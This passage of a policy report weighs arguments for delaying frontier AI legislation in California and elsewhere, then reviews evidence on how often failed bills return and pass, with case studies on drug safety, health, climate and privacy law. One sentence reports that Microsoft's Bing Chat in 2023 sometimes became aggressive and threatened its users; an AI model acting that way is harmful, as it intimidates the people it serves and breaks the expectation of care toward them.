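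Newsom warned that a law about large models could give the public a false sense of security. A weak law could also make stricter rules harder to pass later, which should especially worry people who want them. Legislators have limited time, and once they have voted for something with "AI safety" in the title, they can tell voters they have dealt with the problem. Companies can also point to the existing law whenever someone proposes a stronger one. On this view, it's better to hold out for a good bill than to accept a poor one.

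The first part of this argument is stronger than it was in 2024 because of the problem with thresholds. Someone who reads that California regulates frontier models will probably assume that the law covers the year's most famous models. That assumption is wrong if most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A hospital or insurer that relied on it could be badly misled.

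The political part of the argument has held up less well. Lin expected a first law to establish that regulating AI was legitimate and to be "the beginning rather than the end" of the process. So far, California seems to fit his prediction better than the pessimistic one. The two auditing laws and Newsom's call for mandatory standards came within a year or so of SB 53, and Illinois built on the same template.

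There was more legislative activity after SB 53 passed, which is evidence against the idea that passing a weak law uses up the political will for a stronger one. This evidence is not conclusive, because neither of California's auditing laws compels an audit, and the speed of AI progress in 2026 might have pushed lawmakers to act anyway.

Supporters of a blocked bill don't necessarily give up. After the veto, Ball noticed some of them considering a much broader campaign. He quoted Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, who asked whether people worried about extinction from AI should join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation in backing a single omnibus bill. Ball hoped they wouldn't. Companies that defeat a narrow bill may face a broader one next time, and they should count that among the risks of waiting.

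A company's voluntary safety framework can give the public as much false assurance as a law can, and the state can't enforce it. The risk of false assurance is therefore a poor reason to leave everything voluntary. It is a good reason for a law with narrow coverage to make that coverage obvious, for instance by requiring developers to publish a list of which of their models it applies to.

### Existing law and company practice are enough for now

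Fraud, hacking and murder are illegal whatever tools the criminal uses. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, concludes that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, he says that discussion of these risks still rests mostly on research questions and hypotheticals.

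The developers' own behavior also supports waiting. By early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all publicly committed to practices such as risk assessments and staged releases. If the companies that matter most already do what a bill would require, the bill may achieve little beyond extra paperwork.

Bailey thinks new liability rules would be harmful. He writes that holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models would be like penalizing carmakers for accidents. The comparison doesn't help his case much, because carmakers have to meet government safety standards, and people injured by a defective car can sue the manufacturer.

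A car case also shows a weakness in relying on the courts. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, decided on appeal in 1981, Ford lost after its staff had discussed a danger in internal documents that the other side could obtain. Casper and colleagues argue that companies learn from cases like this to write less down. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible flaw can later sway a jury. Without a duty to keep records, liability puts a company that documents a problem at a disadvantage to one that keeps quiet. Lawsuits for damages also come after the harm, which is little help if the harm is a biological attack.

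The case for trusting company practice has grown stronger in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their pretraining loss over time, though no state law required it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its computation.

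This openness also has limits because it is voluntary. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it didn't want to help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason and perhaps a good one for safety. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But outsiders can't check how METR reached those conclusions, because the company being assessed decided what evidence they could see.

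A statute could instead give the full documents to the government and a redacted version to the public, as Casper and colleagues propose. Officials would have to keep the material secret, but Anthropic would no longer have the final say over who can examine it.

When disclosure is voluntary, companies can also choose not to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Nobody was hurt, and Microsoft fixed the problems, but it never published a report on what had gone wrong, which other developers might have learned from.

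Casado's argument is sound for ordinary crimes that happen to involve AI, where a special statute may add nothing. It is much weaker for information about frontier models, because existing law gives companies a reason to hide some of it, and they disclose the rest only if they choose to.

### Evidence should come first

The last argument for delay is that lawmakers should wait until they know more. It is the most respectable argument, and many of the others depend on it. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their book *AI Snake Oil*, saying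 that estimates of the probability of a disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful because there is no past data to check them against.

Lawmakers have good reason to wait, because a legislature that guesses wrong about which harm will come first can spend years on the wrong one. Bommasani and his co-authors also limited their claim to highly committal policy, though people tend to drop that qualification when they use the need for evidence to argue against any bill at all.

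The problem with waiting is that evidence tends to arrive late. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, a society can still control it fairly easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested and customers depend on the product, so controlling it is slow and expensive.

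Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a clear example. Before release, a government can require more testing but has little evidence of how people would misuse the model. A year later, it may have plenty of evidence but no way to recall the copies.

The "evidence dilemma" in the California report is much the same problem that Collingridge described. He advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

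Casper and colleagues look for a way to learn sooner. They first argue that the evidence available without regulation is biased, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, made nine successful flights before it was destroyed on its tenth.

Industry also produces much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path* had industry ties that the article didn't list. Casper and colleagues compare modern calls for evidence with the testimony of a doctor who urged Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

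Demands for evidence have sometimes been a pretext, but that doesn't show that this one was. Nor is an argument wrong because the person making it owns shares. Bommasani later helped lead the California report, which recommended disclosure rules without waiting for proof of harm.

Their main argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. If scientists don't know whether an ingredient is harmful, that may be a reason to delay the ban, but it is also a reason to require the label, because researchers can't study what people eat without knowing what is in it.

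Applied to AI, the argument is that regulators lack evidence about frontier models, and much of it is inside companies that can lose business or lawsuits by revealing it. Waiting won't change those incentives, but a legal duty to disclose will, so the shortage of evidence is a reason to pass a disclosure law.

The weak point in the argument against waiting is the claim that evidence won't arrive without legislation, because some evidence does. No statute made OpenAI publish its 2025 warning about biological threats, for example. But developers decide which warnings to publish, and a regulator can't tell from the published ones what is missing. The argument can still hold if companies withhold only some of the evidence, as long as that part is important.

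Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of frontier models, internal and external risk assessments, documentation of security and shutdown procedures, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. They compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025, before SB 53 existed. By their count, the United States had only one of the 15 in place, a government AI institute, and none of the seven jurisdictions fully required independent risk assessments.

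Companies might object that disclosure will gradually lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but say it would be because the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is a good answer to anyone who sincerely wants evidence first, though it's less reassuring to a company that expects politicians to overreact to one alarming but harmless incident.

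### Which duties can wait?

Lawmakers can use the distinction between process and substance to review a bill clause by clause. For each duty, they can ask what the state would need to know before the duty could work and what it would learn afterwards. The table applies these questions to the main proposals.

| Duty | What the state needs to know first | What it would learn | Good reason to wait for evidence? |
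|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What counts as an incident | How often models cause harm or come close | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Very little | Dangers that managers have kept quiet | No |
| Published safety framework | Which developers to cover | What each developer tests for and treats as dangerous | No |
| Outside audits | What auditors should check, and who is competent to do it | Whether developers do what they say | Partly |
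| Emergency shutdown power | How to recognize an emergency | Little, until someone uses it | Partly |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Which test results show that a risk is unreasonable | Something, if developers must keep test records | Yes |
| Cap on training computation | How computation relates to danger | Very little | Yes |

The first three duties produce information, and lawmakers need little information before imposing them. If a legislature delays these duties because it lacks evidence, it also delays one of the best ways to get that evidence.

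The knowledge an audit requires depends on what it checks. Even without a settled science of AI risk, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, but certifying that a model is safe would require much more knowledge. The emergency power requires good judgment to use well, but it places little burden on companies until officials use it.

The argument for waiting for evidence still holds for the last two duties. Casper and colleagues themselves call limited understanding a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though "not necessarily decisive". Collingridge's dilemma explains why it isn't decisive. By the time lawmakers understand a technology well enough to regulate it, it may be too widespread to control. For example, a ban on releasing certain models does nothing about a model already on thousands of computers.

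One compromise is to pass the disclosure duties now and decide on limits once the reports come in. This works if developers report near misses before a disaster, because lawmakers will have time to respond. The reports will be of little use if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself. In that case lawmakers would have to act on a prediction, as scientists did with the ozone layer. They predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

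### Does slow social change give lawmakers more time?

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who had all earlier asked for caution about speculative risks, published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which sets out a broader position. It announces a research organization called STABL and describes the organization's worldview with a two-by-two chart. One axis is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society. The other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and organizational inertia.

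Kapoor and colleagues say that many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take only AI's power seriously. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and expect the technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take the "missing" position, which treats both AI's power and institutions seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change.

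If society absorbs AI slowly, there is more time between a new capability and its effects, so delaying a bill by a year does less harm. This argument for waiting may hold for the job market or medicine, where millions of people have to change how they work, but it's less convincing for the harms that frontier AI bills address. A small group can attempt a cyberattack without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganize, although it may face practical obstacles of its own.

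Kapoor and colleagues don't conclude that governments should wait. They say institutions need serious reforms, and they want evidence about AI progress, including the automation of AI research, early enough to serve as a warning. Disclosure requirements would help produce that evidence. Kapoor and colleagues also write that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Their examples are bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

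Their position does count against relying on a frontier AI bill alone. They see making models behave as intended as only one of many defenses, and they consider the most neglected to be resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A legislature that agreed would have more legislation to pass and, because legislatures are among the slow institutions they describe, good reason to start early.

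## How often do failed bills come back and pass?

Delaying a bill in the hope of a better one makes sense only if the better one has a reasonable chance of passing. Political scientists have some data on this, mostly from the US Congress, but not much, because they have tended to study bills that succeed. Their estimates range from under 1% to about 40%, depending on which bills they count and how they define success.

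### Most bills fail

About one bill in 30 introduced in the US Congress becomes law. First Branch Forecast's *Do 218 Co-Sponsors Make a Difference?* (2018), an article in a newsletter about Congress, counts 108,086 bills introduced between 1999 and 2016, of which 3,728 (3.4%) became law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The work of the 116th Congress* gives a figure of 2% for 2019–2021, but that figure includes resolutions, many of which only state an opinion or set a chamber's own rules.

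These percentages are low partly because introducing a bill is easy. Members of Congress introduced an average of 20 proposals each per Congress between 1973 and 2016 and didn't expect most of them to pass. One member told the political scientist Angelina González-Aller that some bills are introduced only to keep a subject on the agenda: "Those ones you introduce and you're done." A frontier AI bill with a determined sponsor and organized supporters has better prospects than bills like those.

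Bills with wide support pass much more often. First Branch Forecast also looked at the 450 House bills from the same period that had at least 218 sponsors, a majority of the House, and found that 22% became law. That is more than six times the overall rate, but nearly four in five still failed. The 22% may overstate the rate for serious legislation, since bills that award medals often collect hundreds of cosponsors.

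Most failures happen early, in committee. Of the 105,636 House bills from 1979 to 2015 in González-Aller's data, 10,378 (just under 10%) passed the House.

Bills that pass the House then go to the Senate. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) tracks the more than 700 House bills that arrived there in each of three Congresses between 2017 and 2023. In each Congress, 28% became law as separate bills, while 56% to 61% died without any Senate action. Very few made it through a Senate committee and then died on the floor.

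A bill that has passed the House therefore has roughly eight times the chance of an ordinary bill. If the session ends before the Senate acts, its sponsor has to start again, but the earlier progress may still help. Volden and Wiseman note that many of the House bills that reached the Senate floor and died there became law in later Congresses. So a deferred bill's chance of passing later depends a great deal on how far it had already got.

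### How many come back?

Before counting how many failed bills return, researchers have to decide when two bills are the same. In *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005) treated a proposal as a set of identical or nearly identical bills, whichever Congress they appeared in. They took a random sample of 60 proposals from the Congress of 1989–1990 and compared official summaries to trace each one back to its first appearance, then forward until it passed or stopped appearing. Most were on the agenda for only a short time, so bills that come back year after year are unusual.

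*The Legislative Recycling Bin* (González-Aller, 2018) used a much larger dataset and a stricter test. It counted a House bill as "recycled" only if the same member had introduced it before under the same title. The distribution of repeats implies that members introduced about a fifth of proposals more than once. About three-quarters of those appeared only twice, and a handful appeared ten times or more.

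González-Aller's method misses many returns. Representative Lucille Roybal-Allard introduced bills to protect the jobs and incomes of domestic abuse survivors 12 times between 1996 and 2013. The bills had five different titles, so they appear in her data as five proposals, three of which never came back. The method also misses bills that a colleague takes over when the sponsor retires and bills that return in the Senate. The one-fifth figure is therefore closer to a minimum than a best estimate.

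*Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025 preprint) finds that members are more likely to bring back a failed bill if it had many cosponsors, especially ones who signed early or sat on the relevant committee. Public and media attention also makes reintroduction more likely. The study covers 2003 to 2023 and matches bills by wording instead of title. An earlier version covering 2003 to 2019, *Getting Support from your Colleagues* (2025), also found that support from the sponsor's own party mattered more.

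González-Aller seems to have found the opposite about attention. In her data, the odds of a repeat were 46% lower for important bills, which she defined as those mentioned in the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, a yearly review of Congress. But she started with all bills, including those that passed the first time and had no need to return. The preprint covers bills that have already failed, so it is more relevant to a deferred AI bill. On that evidence, a prominent AI bill is more likely than most to return.

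Whether a bill comes back also depends on who sponsors it and whether that sponsor stays in Congress. *The Deaths of Ideas in Congress* (Gelman, 2024) found that members eventually stop introducing most ideas, and that ideas disappear more often when their sponsors leave. The average House member in 2013 had served about nine years, long enough to introduce a bill in four or five Congresses. Gelman also found that proposals designed to pass are less likely to persist from one Congress to the next, particularly if their sponsors have expertise and power over the agenda. Some bills that return every two years are therefore meant to make a point rather than to pass.

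### Do returning bills pass?

They do slightly worse than new ones. González-Aller estimated how the chance of success varied with the number of times a member had introduced a bill, after allowing for party, seniority, committee positions and other factors. Each further introduction went with 11% lower odds of getting out of committee, 16% lower odds of passing the House and 21% lower odds of becoming law. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The last result amounts to:

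odds on the nth introduction = odds on the first × 0.79^(n − 1)

Suppose a bill has a 4% chance of passing on its first attempt. Under the formula, its chance falls to 3.2% on the second attempt and 2.5% on the third. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 9%, so reintroducing the bill would improve its overall chance of passing even though each attempt is less likely to succeed than the one before.

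This doesn't mean that reintroducing a bill harms it, because the strongest bills tend to pass at the first attempt, leaving the weaker ones to come back. González-Aller found that members whose views were far from the middle of the House were more likely to reintroduce their bills, and their bills were less likely to get out of committee.

Failed bills come back most often in policy areas where Congress passes few bills. Bills on civil rights, crime, social welfare, labor and health came back at high rates, while those on trade, transport, agriculture and public lands came back at low rates. In an earlier study that González-Aller cites, about 1% of social welfare bills from 1973 to 2002 became law, compared with 10% of public lands bills.

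If a fifth of failed bills return and about 3% of those pass, an ordinary failed bill has about a 0.6% chance of returning and passing at the next attempt. This rough estimate counts only bills that keep the same title and sponsor and pass on their own, so it leaves out the many that pass as part of other bills.

### Bills that pass inside other bills

Congress often enacts a proposal by copying it into a different bill, and the original bill then counts as a failure even if all of its text became law.

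*The Network of Proposed Bills in Congress Reveals both Productivity and Idleness*, by Ryan, Sokhey and Wojcik, describes ten bills about a temporary ban on internet taxes that members introduced in 2001, seven in the Senate and three in the House. A House subcommittee combined large parts of two of them, and the result became law. Counted by bill number, one bill succeeded and nine failed, but Congress had dealt with the issue, and most of the people who wanted the ban extended had reason to be pleased.

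To find such cases at scale, researchers use software similar to plagiarism detectors. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) compared each section of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, with each section of every bill that had failed in the same Congress, and found hundreds of connections. Some provisions had come from Republicans, although no Republican voted for the final law. The bill's number was no guide to its contents, because the bill began as a seven-page proposal on mortgage help for service personnel and grew to 900 pages, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*.

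In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) searched two decades of legislation for "hitchhikers", their term for complete bills that passed inside other bills. About half of the bills that became law passed this way. More Senate bills passed inside House bills than on their own, partly because the Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House. Hitchhikers were more likely to come from the minority party and from members without leadership posts.

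In a typical Congress, members introduce about 10,000 bills, and about 300 become law on their own. If another 300 pass inside other bills, the success rate doubles from about 3% to about 6%.

Bills increasingly become law as part of other measures. *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, examined 30 years of laws and found that more bills now pass this way than separately. Among Senate bills that got past the committee stage, the number enacted inside other measures rose from 36 in the 2017–2019 Congress to 102 in the 2021–2023 Congress. They are usually added to measures that Congress feels it has to pass, such as the annual defense authorization and large budget packages.

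This is encouraging for the sponsor of a failed bill, who may not need to win a separate vote on it. But the research compares bills within a single Congress, so it is better evidence of how a bill can survive its own session than of how often old bills return. Congress also debates these packages less openly than separate bills, so a provision can lose an important clause without many people noticing.

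### Vetoed bills in California

California's governor can block a bill even when it has broad support in the legislature. Newsom vetoed 189 bills in 2024, and nearly all of them had passed with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override him. But the legislature last overrode a governor in 1979. Many sponsors still reintroduce their bills after a veto.

CalMatters' *Zombie bills* (2025) examined more than 2,000 bills introduced in 2025 and found at least 80 that resembled, or exactly matched, ones that Newsom or an earlier governor had vetoed. It relied on the legislature's analyses, so it missed any bill whose analysis didn't mention the old veto. It also left out dozens of returning bills that had died before reaching a governor.

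About a quarter of the 80 bills had support from prominent labor groups, and nearly as many had support from business. Money and organization evidently help a bill return, though some came back only because a legislator cared about the subject. The Republican leader in the Assembly reintroduced a bill on visiting relatives in hospital during pandemics because he had been unable to see his dying aunt, but the bill didn't get a hearing.

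By October 2025, Newsom had vetoed six of these bills a second time, CalMatters reported. They included proposals on heat illness among farmworkers, nursing degrees at community colleges and insurance coverage for menopause treatment. He called some of them "nearly identical" to the earlier versions and gave the same reasons. Another proposal, to audit the diversity of the governor's appointees, had already been vetoed six times in six years.

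Newsom vetoed six of the 80 revived bills, but there is no public tally of what happened to the other 74. Some became law, others stalled in committee, and some could still have passed in 2026, the second year of the session. Whether six vetoes is a low number depends on how many revived bills reached him. He vetoed 13.4% of all the bills that reached him in 2025, so six would be about average if around 45 of them were revived bills. If only 20 were, he vetoed revived bills at more than twice his overall rate.

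Two of the bills that came back passed in a weaker form. Assemblymember Ash Kalra had spent seven years on a bill to stop foreign labor contractors from exploiting workers. Newsom signed it in 2025 after Kalra narrowed it to farmworkers, which answered the governor's objection. Newsom also signed a bill on private equity firms that buy medical practices. The 2024 version would have let the attorney general block certain sales, while the version he signed mainly barred investors from interfering with doctors' decisions.

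Sending a governor the same bill again after a veto seems to be a poor strategy, though changing the bill doesn't guarantee a signature. Resubmitting the same text makes more sense if the sponsor is waiting for a different governor. The Teamsters union, which wants to restrict driverless trucks, told CalMatters it would wait for the next governor if Newsom vetoed its bill a third time.

### How the pharmacy bill became law

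SB 41 is a good case to study because it got past two vetoes with much of its substance intact. It regulates pharmacy benefit managers, companies that run prescription drug coverage for insurers and employers. These companies negotiate discounts with drug manufacturers and decide how much to pay pharmacies. Critics say the managers keep too much of the money and send patients to pharmacies they own.

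The legislature first tried to deal with one part of this in 2021 with SB 524, which would have stopped health plans and their benefit managers from steering patients to particular pharmacies. Newsom vetoed it. In 2024, Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, got a much broader bill, SB 966, through the legislature. It would have required benefit managers to get a license from the state's insurance department and restricted how they made money. Newsom vetoed that as well. He agreed that the companies needed more oversight but doubted that such a broad licensing scheme would lower prices, and he wanted the state to collect more data first.

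Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 41. Licensing moved to a separate budget bill, which gave the job to the department that regulates health plans and required the companies to report data. SB 41 banned the companies from charging an insurer more for a drug than they paid the pharmacy, required them to pass on manufacturers' discounts, and limited their ability to favor their own pharmacies. Newsom signed it in October 2025, four years after the first veto and about a year after the second.

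The licensing proposal passed inside a budget bill after a year's delay, with a different regulator in charge, although a search by bill number would show that it failed in 2024 and never returned. The governor got his data collection and Wiener got most of what he had wanted, so the delay produced something close to the improved law that supporters of waiting hope for.

Wiener's AI bill followed the same timetable, but it came back as SB 53 without the audits, the shutdown requirement or the limit on release. Newsom objected mostly to how SB 966 would regulate, and Wiener could meet that objection by moving the licensing elsewhere. Such a compromise is much harder to find when opponents object to the duty itself.

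### Why timing matters

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why a proposal can stall for years and then pass within months. People must see a problem as urgent at the same time as someone has a workable proposal ready and the political conditions are right. Kingdon called the short period when this happens a policy window. A disaster or an election can open one, and it closes when attention moves on, the people in charge change, or lawmakers feel they have done enough.

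On this theory, a legislature that defers a bill may lose more than a year or two, because the bill may not have enough votes until something else goes wrong. The theory also gives sponsors a reason to keep reintroducing bills that can't pass yet, since a proposal has to be ready when the window opens.

Gelman's results fit the second part of this. More ideas disappeared when a sponsor left, but not when a policy window closed. Members apparently keep introducing bills even when conditions are unfavorable. This helps ideas survive, but it also means that a bill's reintroduction is weak evidence that the window has reopened.

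Even when people are paying attention, the side that wants no change has an advantage. A bill has to pass every stage, so its opponents need to stop it only once. Legislators also know roughly how the current arrangements work but can only guess how new ones would work.

The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors tried to measure this advantage. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about a random sample of nearly 100 federal issues, then followed the issues for about four years. About 60% of the campaigns to change policy failed. The side with more money didn't reliably win, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the variation in success. When policy did change, the change tended to be large.

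This sample is probably a better comparison for a frontier AI bill than ordinary bills are, because lobbyists were working on every issue in it. It suggests that a contested proposal has a real but less than even chance of success over four years. The weak effect of money is also mildly reassuring for supporters of AI bills, who usually have less of it than the companies. But an industry that prefers no law doesn't have to outspend its opponents if the status quo already favors it.

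### What are a prominent bill's chances?

The table puts the main figures for Congress together. None of them directly measures how often a prominent bill passes after failing once.

| Group | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All bills, counted separately (First Branch Forecast) | 1999–2016 | 3.4% became law |
| All bills, including those enacted inside others (estimate from LegBranch's figures) | A typical Congress | About 6% became law |
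| House bills with at least 218 sponsors (First Branch Forecast) | 1999–2016 | 22% became law |
| House bills that reached the Senate (Volden and Wiseman) | 2017–2023 | 28% became law separately; 35% to 40% including those enacted inside others |
| Issues with active lobbying (Baumgartner and co-authors) | About four years | Policy changed in about 40% |

González-Aller's results also suggest that prominence matters. In her model, a mention in the *Almanac* multiplied a bill's odds of becoming law by about 12. All else equal, that would raise a bill's chance from 2.5% to about 23%. But the *Almanac* reviews the year, and its editors are more likely to mention a bill that has passed, so the true effect of being prominent beforehand must be smaller.

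A prominent federal bill that has failed once and still has an active sponsor probably has a 10% to 30% chance of passing in some form in each later Congress. If the attempts were independent, its chance over two Congresses, or four years, would be about 20% to 50%. They usually aren't, because the committee chair or industry that blocked the bill the first time is often still there the second time. The upper end is therefore optimistic unless something has changed.

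This range is a judgment, and better data could easily change it, but the evidence is firm enough to rule out the extremes. A prominent bill has better odds than the thousands that nobody tries to pass. Still, even bills that a majority of the House supports usually fail, so lawmakers can't count on a failed bill passing later.

Sponsors revive bills they think are worth another attempt, often because the bills have collected cosponsors or found powerful backers. The pass rate among revived bills is therefore higher than the chance that a newly failed bill will eventually pass, since that bill may never be reintroduced.

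Prominence can hurt a bill as well as help it. A well-known bill attracts lobbyists and becomes a test of party loyalty, while legislators can add a little-known one to a budget package without much notice. The averages combine popular bills with divisive ones, so we can't use them to predict which kind a frontier AI bill will be.

There isn't enough information to give the percentage of failed California bills that later pass. An average over many bills would be of limited use anyway, because so much depends on one governor's opinion. The best guide to whether a vetoed bill will pass later is whether the new version deals with the reason for the veto.

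All of these figures include laws that do much less than the original bill. Kalra's law protects only farmworkers, and the private equity law doesn't let the attorney general block a sale. The chance of later passing a law with the main duties intact must therefore be lower than 20% to 50%, but no dataset shows how much lower. Lawmakers who defer a bill for the sake of one duty, such as a compulsory audit, should assume a chance at the lower end of that range or below it.

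## What became of prominent bills that failed at the first attempt?

Individual cases help explain why a failed bill eventually passes and how much of it survives, which pass rates don't. Of the six bills below, three US bills led to laws: one on drug safety after 5 years, one on health care after 16 and one on climate after 13. A US privacy bill, Canada's AI bill and the UK's promised AI bill have not led to laws.

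These six famous cases, chosen because they are instructive, illustrate how failed bills come back, but they are too selective a sample to conclude that half of failed bills eventually pass. Historians remember the drug bill of 1933 largely because of the law of 1938, and nobody writes about most of the bills that disappeared. Volden and Wiseman (2011) similarly complain in *Breaking Gridlock* that health policy scholars had studied a handful of well-known proposals in great detail, while House members introduced 9,740 health bills between 1973 and 2002.

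### Drug safety, 1933 to 1938

In 1933 an American company could sell a new medicine without testing it. The 1906 law still in force dealt mainly with adulterated and mislabeled products. That June, Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to extend regulation to cosmetics and medical devices and to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over drug advertising.

Makers of patent medicines fought the bill, and newspapers that depended on their advertisements had good reason to help them. Congress also argued for years about which agency should regulate advertising. Copeland kept reintroducing weaker versions. The Senate passed one in 1935 and another in early 1937, but neither became law.

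In autumn 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, without testing the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't.

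President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. Its most important new rule made companies submit evidence of safety to the FDA before selling a new drug. The 1933 bill had no such rule, so it probably wouldn't have prevented the deaths. The final law was weaker than the 1933 bill on advertising, since Congress had given most of the authority over it to the Federal Trade Commission a few months earlier.

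Of the six cases, this one is the strongest argument for waiting, because the later law was much stronger on the point that mattered most. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used the law's new rule to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market.

But Congress learned from the deaths which rule to add, and it could have added that rule to an existing law. It did something similar in 1962, when it amended the 1938 Act to require evidence that drugs work.

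### Health reform, 1993 to 2010

President Clinton's health bill reached Congress in the autumn of 1993 and ran to more than 1,300 pages. It would have guaranteed insurance to everyone, made employers pay most of the cost for their workers, and had most people buy coverage through new regional bodies called health alliances. Insurers and small-business groups campaigned against it, people who already had insurance worried about losing it, and Democrats split their support among several rival bills. Senate leaders gave up in September 1994.

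Better tactics might not have saved the bill. Volden and Wiseman cite an analysis of senators' preferences that found no coalition for change could have reached the 60 votes needed to end debate. Republicans won both chambers that November.

Congress took up parts of the health care agenda again much sooner than the whole. It passed a law in 1996 to help people keep their insurance when they changed jobs, created a health insurance program for children from poorer families in 1997, and added a prescription drug benefit for older people in 2003. A count of only comprehensive bills would miss all three laws.

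President Obama signed the Affordable Care Act in March 2010, years after President Clinton's health plan failed. The act fell short of universal insurance but went much further than most observers of Clinton's failure had thought possible. In 1995 the political scientists Sven Steinmo and Jon Watts had argued that American institutions would always cause comprehensive national health insurance to fail. Volden and Wiseman found that health bills were far more likely to stall than bills in most other areas.

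The main change was that Democrats briefly held 60 Senate seats. The Obama administration had also negotiated with drug companies and hospitals instead of fighting them all at once, and Massachusetts had been running a similar scheme since 2006.

The 2010 law had no compulsory health alliances and left most employer insurance in place. Its requirement that individuals buy insurance was closer to a Republican alternative from 1993 than to Clinton's bill. The number of uninsured Americans fell from more than 45 million in 2010 to fewer than 30 million in 2016, but Clinton had aimed to cover everyone.

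An earlier episode is even closer to the choice in this report. In 1974 President Nixon proposed a national health insurance plan based on employer coverage, and Senator Edward Kennedy was willing to compromise. Labor unions wanted to wait for the more sympathetic Congress they expected after that year's elections. The elections did produce a more Democratic Congress, but it didn't pass national health insurance, and no comprehensive law passed until 2010, 36 years after Nixon's proposal.

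### Climate legislation, 2009 to 2022

The House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions, lowering the cap to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. It would also have issued permits that companies could trade, so that those able to cut emissions cheaply would cut more and sell their spare permits.

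The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and several Democrats from states with coal mines or heavy industry opposed it. The country was in its worst recession in decades, and health reform had used up much of the Democrats' time and goodwill. Some environmental groups, including Greenpeace, thought the bill was too weak to support. Senate leaders abandoned it in July 2010.

In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which had no national cap on emissions. It offered about $370 billion in tax credits and other spending for purposes such as clean energy and electric cars. Its main emissions charge was a fee on methane leaks from large oil and gas facilities.

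This was possible because supporters used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass measures on taxes and spending by a simple majority. They also won over Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, whose vote they needed in an evenly divided Senate. Reconciliation rules exclude provisions without a real effect on the budget. A tax credit qualifies easily, but a requirement to publish a safety framework probably wouldn't, so supporters of frontier AI bills can't count on the same route.

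The delay did less damage at first than supporters of the 2009 bill might have expected. US emissions in 2020 were about a fifth below 2005 levels, partly because of the pandemic and partly because power companies had replaced coal with cheap gas. A cap would have mattered more in the following decades. Congress cut back many of the new subsidies in July 2025.

### Federal privacy law since 2022

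The American Data Privacy and Protection Act had much better prospects than most bills. It would have limited the personal data companies could collect and let people see and delete what companies held about them. A House committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022.

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 never reached the floor. It was opposed by two lawmakers who wanted more protection. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that it would displace stronger protections in California, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

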